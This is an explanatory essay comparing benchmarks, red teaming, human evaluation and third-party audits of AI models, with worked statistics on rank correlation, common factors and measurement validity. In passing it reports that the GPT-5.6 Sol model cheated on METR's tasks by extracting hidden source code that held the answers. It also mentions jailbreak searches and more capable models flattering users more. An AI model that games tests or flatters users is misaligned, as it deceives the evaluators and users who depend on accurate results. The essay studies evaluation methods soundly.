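# Do different AI evaluations agree? Benchmarks, red teaming, human studies and audits compared

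## The main evaluation methods and what it means for them to agree

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out something about an AI system, such as how well it writes software, how often it gives out dangerous information, or whether people work better with it than without it. The companies that build the systems, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes all run evaluations. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk, and that people choosing between systems commonly rely on published results rather than running their own tests.

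Most of those results come from benchmarks, red teaming, human evaluation and third-party audits. If the four methods agreed about a system, it would hardly matter which one a regulator or buyer consulted. It is harder than it looks to tell whether they agree, partly because agreement can mean several things.

### One system, four methods

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that OpenAI released to selected partners on June 26, 2026, went through all four.

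A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. People do most of the judging in advance, when they write the items and the scoring rule. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the items are command-line tasks, a program checks each outcome, and the result is a percentage. Sol set a record on this benchmark, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also ran benchmarks on the model before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol beat every human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge, and on three of them it also beat every model SecureBio had tested before. SecureBio also gave it longer tasks with tools, such as writing code to operate a laboratory robot.

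Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system fail. The test items aren't fixed in advance, and testers use each response to decide what to try next. They report the failures they found and often an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of targets) on which the search produced a failure. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used expert humans, external testers and more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. The automated part of the search looked for universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards on many kinds of request. A search may find nothing because the system is robust or because the searchers stopped too early, so a red-teaming result is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into it. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared way of reporting AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) grant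 that static benchmarks allow standardised comparisons, but argue that many high-impact risks come to light through red teaming and the investigation of failures in deployed systems.

Human evaluation covers two different activities. In one, people rate a system's outputs or write a judgement of them. SecureBio's scientists did this with Sol by putting biological questions with both peaceful and harmful uses to a "railfree" variant, which lacked the usual guardrails, and assessing the responses by hand. In the other, researchers study people while they use the system, for instance by comparing how a group with access and a group without it do at the same task. This measures how well the people perform, and the result may be low even when the outputs look excellent.

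In a third-party audit, an outside body assesses a developer's systems, practices or claims and reports its own conclusions. The non-profit research group METR (2026) assessed Sol in this way. OpenAI gave it the final model, a railfree version, the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer) and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. METR's staff ran a benchmark of software tasks, read what the model had done and weighed the results against information from OpenAI. They concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and that it stayed below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. They also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported misbehaviour by the model, which they took as a good sign about the company's ability to catch worse misbehaviour.

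Some would reserve the word "audit" for something more demanding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. They propose four levels of assurance and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. METR warned readers not to take its work on Sol as robust formal oversight.

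As the example shows, the methods overlap. METR's audit included a benchmark, and SecureBio combined benchmarks with human judgement in a single report. So when two evaluations disagree, it can take some work to find out which component they disagree on.

### Who does the evaluating

Longpre and colleagues place evaluators on a spectrum of independence from the developer. A first-party evaluator is the developer itself, a second-party evaluator works for the developer under contract, and a third-party evaluator is independent. The same organisation can hold more than one of these positions. Among the 248 post-release sources that Reuel and colleagues collected, 20 came from developers that reported results for their own models alongside results for competitors' models. The researchers counted the developers' results for their own models as first-party and their results for competitors' models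 as third-party.

Developers who evaluate their own models know the most about them but have the clearest conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that outside evaluators may be free of conflicts but still lack the access they need to judge a risk. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models before release and have found safety issues that developers then fixed.

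The boundary between second and third party is blurry in practice. METR states, on the page that carries its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It labels each evaluation either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve of the fifteen evaluations listed are partnerships. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to evaluate them.

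AI companies set terms when they give METR access. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI reviewed the text on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that rested on non-public information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined a company's research rather than a single model, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR is a third party financially, but less clearly so in its control over publication.

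### Capability and propensity

Some evaluators also measure capability, which is what a system can do when made to try, while others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. These need separate scores because a model might be able to write a convincing phishing email but almost never do so when asked.

Safety evaluations and capability assessments call for different set-ups. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, because the vast majority of use happens there, and capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound. Two figures from the same company about the same model can therefore reflect quite different conditions. The model variant matters too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company used a "helpful-only" variant with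 reduced safety training to measure how well the model could plan and run a covert influence operation. A refusal during this test would have hidden the capability.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. This distinction gives a reason to interpret successes and failures differently. A genuine success is good evidence of competence, but a failure might come from a lack of competence, a refusal, a badly written prompt or poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluator did a poor job of drawing out the system's best or worst performance.

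*PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools and were under pressure, and found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities by extending item response theory, a family of models that relate a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty to the chance of success. The researchers tried the method on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Between systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance, so propensities can affect scores that people read as measures of capability.

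METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) at which a model succeeds half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheating attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The model and tasks were the same for all three estimates, which differ only in how the model's propensity to cheat was scored.

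### The same score, the same ranking, the same verdict

Two evaluations can agree in three ways. The strictest is that they give the same score. This applies only when they use the same scale, and usually they don't. A percentage on Terminal-Bench, for example, can't be compared directly with a time horizon in hours. A looser kind of agreement is that they rank several systems in the same order. The third is that they lead to the same verdict, such as "safe enough to release" or "below the threshold".

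Researchers usually measure agreement in ranking with a rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). The commonest is Spearman's. Where there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems, d is the difference between a system's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose one test ranks five systems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same systems 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. Six times 4 is 24, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, and so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

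Despite their correlation of 0.8, the two tests rank different systems first, and the top rank is all that matters to someone who wants the best system. With only five systems, a correlation that high is also not very hard to reach by chance. Five systems can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 8 of those have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given order, so a random ranking would reach that level about 7% of the time.

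Two tests can rank systems identically and still lead to opposite decisions. Suppose five systems give unsafe responses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9% of the time on one test, and 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90% of the time on another. The order is the same, so ρ is exactly 1. But if a regulator set a limit of 10%, all five systems would pass the first test and fail the second. The correlation doesn't help the regulator decide which test to believe, because it reflects only the order of the rates, and the limit applies to their size. The regulator would need to know which test's rates are closer to those in actual use.

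Two tests can also rank models in opposite orders even though every model passes both. If five models have unsafe rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% on one test and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1% on the other, the correlation is −1, but all five pass both tests.

Most decisions need evaluations to agree on a verdict, but such agreement can be weak evidence. METR based its verdict on Sol on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, not on its three time-horizon figures. When an outside evaluator relies on the developer's data, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators who worked separately. Similarly, Anthropic wrote that external testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its own finding on AI research capabilities. METR, whose summary appears in the same system card, had called its evaluation preliminary and had not set out to check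 compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the two findings are compatible but don't amount to independent confirmation.

### Reliability and validity

Before comparing two tests, evaluators should check how reliable each one is, meaning how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. For audits, Brundage and colleagues use the term inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Repeating a test on an AI system is difficult because developers keep changing the system. For the same reason, an audit conclusion that was accurate when reached may mislead within days or weeks.

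Validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct, the thing it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. METR's figures for Sol have problems with both reliability and validity. With cheating scored as failure, the estimate is 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. More tasks and attempts could narrow that interval, but they would not settle the validity question of whether a success achieved by cheating should count in a measure of ability.

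Both problems are common. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many apparent wins could be chance. Roughly half tried to test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition of it. Two benchmarks of "harmlessness" may therefore disagree because they measure different things.

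Psychologists have long had this difficulty with personality and intelligence tests, and they use two terms for it. Convergent validity is the degree to which different tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is the degree to which tests of different constructs give different results. Discriminant validity matters because a shared format or scoring rule may be the only reason two tests agree, which is called a method effect. Psychologists look for method effects with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that compares several constructs, each measured by several methods.

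### Four views

There are four main views of why AI evaluations agree or disagree. The first is that most evaluations measure the same general ability, which some systems have more of than others, so they agree more than their variety would suggest. The second, opposing view is that a score depends as much on the test procedure, including the prompt, the surrounding software and the judge, as on the system. The third is that disagreement is normal because benchmarks, red teaming, user studies and audits are used to answer different questions. The fourth is that results depend on evaluators' interests, which influence what gets tested, how thoroughly it is tested and what the public hears about it.

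## The view that evaluations share one common signal

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, checked how similarly 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a mathematics test and a coding test. The last two figures are surprisingly close. If mathematics and coding were separate skills, a model's rank in one would barely help predict its rank in the other.

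According to the common-signal view, one underlying ability accounts for most of the differences between models, and each capability evaluation measures that ability with some noise. If this is right, a buyer with results from one decent test can predict the results of most others, and arguments over which test is best matter less than they seem to.

### Two ways to look for a common factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain this.

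Principal component analysis is one way to find such a factor. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it serves as a summary score. The share of the total variance that the component captures shows how much of the table a single number per model could reproduce. Factor analysis is a similar method that sets aside the part of each score that no other benchmark shares.

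The share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how well they agree. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. Five benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 give 84%. Five unrelated benchmarks still give 20%, and two benchmarks reach 64% with a correlation of only 0.28.

The other tool is item response theory, which estimates abilities and difficulties together. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

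P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0, and a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference counts, so a model with ability 3 also has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 2.

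With this method, analysts can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests and so link the tests' difficulties. But the formula assumes that each model has a single ability, which is the claim in dispute. The evidence for that claim is how well the fitted formula predicts scores, not the fact that it can be fitted.

### How many factors there are

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. But a single factor fitted their data poorly,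 so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

Later studies have mostly found one large factor. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that the first component of twelve capability benchmarks captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that the first component captured 75% on eight Danish-language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor was enough, accounting for 75% of the variance. The researchers saw this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing. Krakauer's figure is higher, at 90%, but comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks. In human test batteries, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%.

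Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is the main dissenter. Kearns compared scores on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark with random data of the same shape and concluded that five factors were worth keeping. In a conventional analysis, one of the five accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns suspects that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. But when Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale, the analysis instead produced two factors of similar size (41% and 37%) and a smaller third (14%), and adding model size barely changed those shares. So the number of factors seems to depend a good deal on the scale an analyst chooses for the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting counts to the choice of tests and models.

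None of these studies found that benchmarks are unrelated. They disagree about how much structure remains underneath the general factor.

### Composite indices

If one factor dominates, it makes sense to estimate it directly, and several groups now do. The best-known result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They apply the Rasch model to whole benchmarks and add a slope for each benchmark, which reflects how sharply scores rise with capability. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

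Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture a model's capabilities, but they tested how well scores could be explained by assuming that one could. The assumption worked quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variance in scores on average. They also used the capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons, fitting a line on about 60% of the models. On the remaining models, the estimates accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

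Agreement between indices built from different tests is better evidence, because it can't come from reusing the same scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with a capability measure built from a different set of benchmarks, and finds a correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.97 over 118 model versions. *Messier* (2026) describes a Rasch model fitted to results on agent tasks, in which an AI model works through many steps with tools. The resulting ranking of 74 models agreed with Epoch's. A buyer choosing between an old model and a new one could have used any of these indices and reached the same answer.

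Epoch scales its Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These scores have no meaning outside the scale, whereas a time horizon refers to hours of human work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because the ECI is harder to interpret but can combine many more benchmarks. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch's standard for an employee.

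The method is still changing. Barry (2026) introduced a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Tim H (2026) then pointed out, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the results depend on how perfect scores are treated. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so an analyst may trim a perfect score to just below it. Under the Rasch formula, trimming to 99% puts ability 4.6 units above difficulty, while trimming to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

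### Weak models, strong models and near-equals

The most serious statistical objection is that these studies compare models that differ widely in ability. Suppose two tests each rank eight models, four strong and four weak, and both put every strong model above every weak one. Test A ranks the strong models 1, 2, 3, 4, and test B ranks them 2, 4, 1, 3. The squared differences add up to 10, so the rank correlation (ρ) among the strong models is 1 − 60/60 = 0. If the weak models are shuffled in the same way, their correlation is also 0. But across all eight models the squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76.

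That is a little higher than Epoch's median of 0.73, even though the two tests behind it agree only on which models are strong and which are weak. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in much the same order.

Two of the 2026 studies allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Krakauer subtracted from each score what a straight-line trend would predict for the model's release date, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns subtracted the effect of model size, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the agreement therefore remains, at least in these data, though neither adjustment shows how well the evaluations agree on the few top models.

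Two of Epoch's indexes rank GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in opposite orders. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. Even the general scores are not stable enough to separate the two models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October 23, give Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166, which is two points above Lee's figure and as large a difference as Lee reports between the models. Epoch notes that scores can shift when it adds new results, even for models whose own data haven't changed.

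Proponents can reasonably reply that the common-signal view predicts low agreement between tests on frontier models, because those models have similar abilities. Suppose each test score is the model's true ability plus an independent error, and the errors on both tests have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the tests is then the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and error. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. If only models of similar ability are included, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though the tests are the same and still measure a single ability.

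The reply works only if the disagreements look random, and some don't. Random errors would not consistently favour the same developer. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic's models had done better on software than their general index implied across most generations. Their shortfall in mathematics was less stable and may be closing.

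Krakauer looked for the same kind of structure by removing the first component and examining the correlations that remained. They averaged −0.24. An average near −0.25 is almost guaranteed here, because the first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally and what remains has to roughly cancel out, so it is weak evidence that models trade one skill for another. The pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). Krakauer also found that the first component of a four-benchmark set captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, so the fall may not mean much.

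### One ability, or many that rise together

A common factor isn't necessarily an ability. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a cause, something inside the test-taker that makes the scores correlate. The evidence so far supports the regularity but doesn't settle whether such a cause exists.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for this common signal. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. In Epoch's analysis, the first component explained about half the variance in scores, and the second was barely distinguishable from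 noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Epoch took this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Shared training data could produce a common factor too. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise for benchmarks they know about, which has no real parallel in the testing of people. Shared formats could also produce one. Eight of the twelve capability benchmarks used by Ren and colleagues are multiple choice, so a model that is good at that format would score higher on all eight. The results from *Messier* suggest that format isn't the whole explanation, because agent tasks have little in common with multiple-choice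 questions. They don't rule out shared data or simultaneous effort by developers.

Proponents can argue that someone choosing a model doesn't need to know why scores on different benchmarks rise together. As long as developers keep improving everything at once, a composite index will predict the next benchmark whether or not the scores reflect a single underlying ability. This seems right for the tasks developers care about. For a task nobody has worked on, the prediction is reliable only if such an ability exists. Epoch suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it saw in training.

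### Why the view fits capability better than propensity

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks also follow the common factor. They gave each of their 26 chat models a capability score from the first principal component, rescored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between capability and safety scores. They did the same with each model's training compute, where they could estimate it. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

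| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
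| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The benchmarks at the top of the table track capability about as closely as the two exams track each other. These benchmarks therefore lack discriminant validity. A developer could train a larger model, see its scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA rise, and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

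More capable models tended to flatter users more, and this correlation was as strong as a typical one between two capability benchmarks. General capability was therefore a misleading sign of overall quality in this case. The two bias benchmarks were only weakly related to capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this for any benchmark without measuring it. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

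There are reasons to expect some such divide. Every developer wants correct answers, so capability scores tend to rise together. Propensities depend more on choices that vary between developers, such as how readily a model should refuse a request. It is also often unclear which direction is better, since a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. An index built only from capability benchmarks can't reveal a separate propensity factor, however large. Lee lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, four points below the leader at the time, but a buyer could not have told from that score how often Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

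## The view that a score depends on the test procedure as much as on the system

METR's three estimates of Sol's time horizon differed only in how METR counted cheating. Proponents of the second view think this case is unusual only in how far apart the estimates were. Every evaluation requires someone to choose a definition, a set of questions, a prompt, an answer format and a scorer (the judge, instructions, scale and threshold that turn a response into a score). Proponents think these choices can change a score as much as switching models would.

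The argument comes from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they can't observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought it to computing. The paper separates a construct, such as socioeconomic status, from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it, such as looking up a person's income. Its most serious example is software that selects American patients for extra care. The care programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted future costs. Black patients had cost less to treat than white patients with similar needs, so more accurate cost predictions would still have understated their needs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

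Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security. Two programs that predict reoffending would probably agree if both counted arrests as crimes, and both would miss crimes that led to no arrest. The correlations between benchmarks in the previous section can likewise come from shared faults as well as from measuring the same ability.

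### Four levels between a concept and a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published for political scientists in 2001. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to things one can observe.
- The measurement instruments are the practical means of observing them, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
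- The measurements are the resulting scores.

Proponents of this view give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first picks the groups and lists the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals. The evaluator then decides who will look for these patterns (sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers) and writes instructions for them. They count the patterns in a sample of the system's outputs only after these steps.

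Suppose two teams measure the harmfulness of the same 100 responses to prohibited requests. Team A defines a harmful response as one that complies with the request. It uses a program that searches for refusal phrases, finds them in 60 responses and counts the other 40 as harmful. Team B defines a harmful response as one that would help an attacker more than a web search would. Its experts read all 100 responses and find 10 that meet this definition. Team A reports a harm rate of 40% and Team B reports 10%, though both may have done their work honestly and well.

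Suppose Team C uses Team A's definition but has people read the responses. They find that 15 of the 60 apparent refusals apologise and then comply, so Team C reports 55%. Teams A and C can settle their disagreement by looking at those 15 responses, because they share a definition. Rereading the responses would not settle the disagreement between Teams A and B, because their definitions differ. Wallach and colleagues make the general point that when two tests share a systematised concept, different scores suggest a fault in an instrument, but when the concepts differ, the fault may lie in the definition, the instrument or both.

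They argue that evaluators should write the definition down separately, partly so that people who can't read the code can still dispute it. *Position* criticises benchmark builders for often going straight from a vague concept to an instrument. CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of stereotypes, relied on crowdworkers without telling them precisely what a stereotype was, so they might have disagreed about whether a true generalisation counts, for example. This makes the weak correlation between CrowS-Pairs and capability harder to interpret. It could mean that avoiding stereotypes is a separate property from capability, or that the benchmark doesn't measure any one property well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, raise a similar problem with other safety tests, objecting that refusal rates and keyword matches are quite different from actual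 harm.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

An evaluator can find out how much of a score comes from the procedure by varying the construct and the procedure separately. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a table for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, where "trait" means a construct. In the invented example below, evaluators test many models for truthfulness and harmlessness, once with multiple-choice questions and once in open conversation, and correlate the four sets of scores. The diagonal gives each test's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat of itself.

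| | Truthfulness, multiple choice | Harmlessness, multiple choice | Truthfulness, conversation | Harmlessness, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 0.85 | | | |
| Harmlessness, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Truthfulness, conversation | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | |
| Harmlessness, conversation | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If the tests measured the traits they are named after, the two harmlessness tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with any test of truthfulness. They correlate at only 0.35, while tests of different traits in the same format correlate at 0.70. A model's result on the multiple-choice harmlessness test therefore predicts its multiple-choice truthfulness better than its harmlessness in conversation. Both convergent and discriminant validity are poor, and a buyer wanting a harmless chatbot would learn little from the multiple-choice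 test.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the method effect, if we assume that trait, format and noise contribute independently to each score and that the two formats have nothing in common. Two tests of one trait in different formats then share only the trait, so their correlation of 0.35 means that the trait accounts for 35% of the variance. Tests that differ in both trait and format correlate at 0.20, which reflects any connection between truthfulness and harmlessness. Testing both traits in the same format raises the correlation to 0.70, so the format accounts for the additional 50%. Noise makes up the remaining 15%. Repeating the tests would not expose the problem, because the format would affect the scores in the same way each time.

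A method effect this large can exist alongside a large general factor. The first principal component of these four tests captures 56% of the variance, which a proponent of the common-signal view could reasonably cite. But the second component, which separates multiple choice from conversation, captures 29%, and the third, which separates truthfulness from harmlessness, captures 11%. Format therefore mattered more than the property under test, and the first component alone does not show this.

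After a failure like this, either test could be wrong, or both could be good tests of different things. Picking the harmless answer in a quiz and behaving harmlessly in conversation may be separate abilities, even if both are called harmlessness. The comparison also needs many models. With only 20, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.35 would run from about −0.1 to 0.7.

### Generalizability theory

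The matrix works for a few traits and methods. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, can handle many sources of variation at once and estimate how much more testing an evaluator would need. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* (Rast and Clayson, 2026) sets out the standard version for people taking tests. With AI models in place of people, each score is the sum of four parts: an overall average, the model's general level, the benchmark's general difficulty and a remainder. The remainder contains noise and the interaction between model and benchmark, since some models do better on a particular benchmark than expected from their general level.

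For ranking models, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(interaction and error) / n)

where each σ² is a variance and n is the number of benchmarks in the average. G is roughly the correlation one should expect between average scores on one set of n benchmarks and on another set of the same size, drawn from the same pool.

Suppose differences between models account for 10 units of variance, and interaction and error account for 70. With one benchmark, G = 10/(10 + 70) = 0.125, so a second benchmark would produce an almost unrelated ranking. With ten benchmarks, G = 10/(10 + 7) = 0.59. Reaching 0.8, a conventional standard for reliability, would take 28 benchmarks.

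The formula leaves out benchmark difficulty because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. Difficulty matters when a regulator sets a pass mark, since a model might then fail only because it took a harder test. Rast and Clayson give a second coefficient for such decisions, which also counts difficulty as error. If difficulty had a variance of 20 units in the example, the coefficient for ten benchmarks would fall from 0.59 to 10/(10 + 7 + 2) = 0.53.

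These numbers look much too pessimistic for capability. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks corresponds to roughly 73 units for the model and 27 for everything else that affects the ranking, although Epoch was comparing models of very different strength. There is less evidence on safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for four safety benchmarks together, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

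Adding benchmarks helps only if their quirks are independent, and ten multiple-choice benchmarks would share the quirk of their format. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured a similar limit for benchmarks judged by a language model. Anand tested 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) and had nine judge models score the responses from 0 to 5, three times each. On two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variance in scores.

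That figure overstates the procedure's influence, because much of the other variance averages out over many questions. With 30 questions and one judge, the coefficient for MT-Bench was 0.46. Adding questions can't remove disagreement between judges about which systems are better, so the coefficient could not exceed 0.60 with a single judge from this panel. When Anand kept only the six current judge models, the limit rose to just under 0.80.

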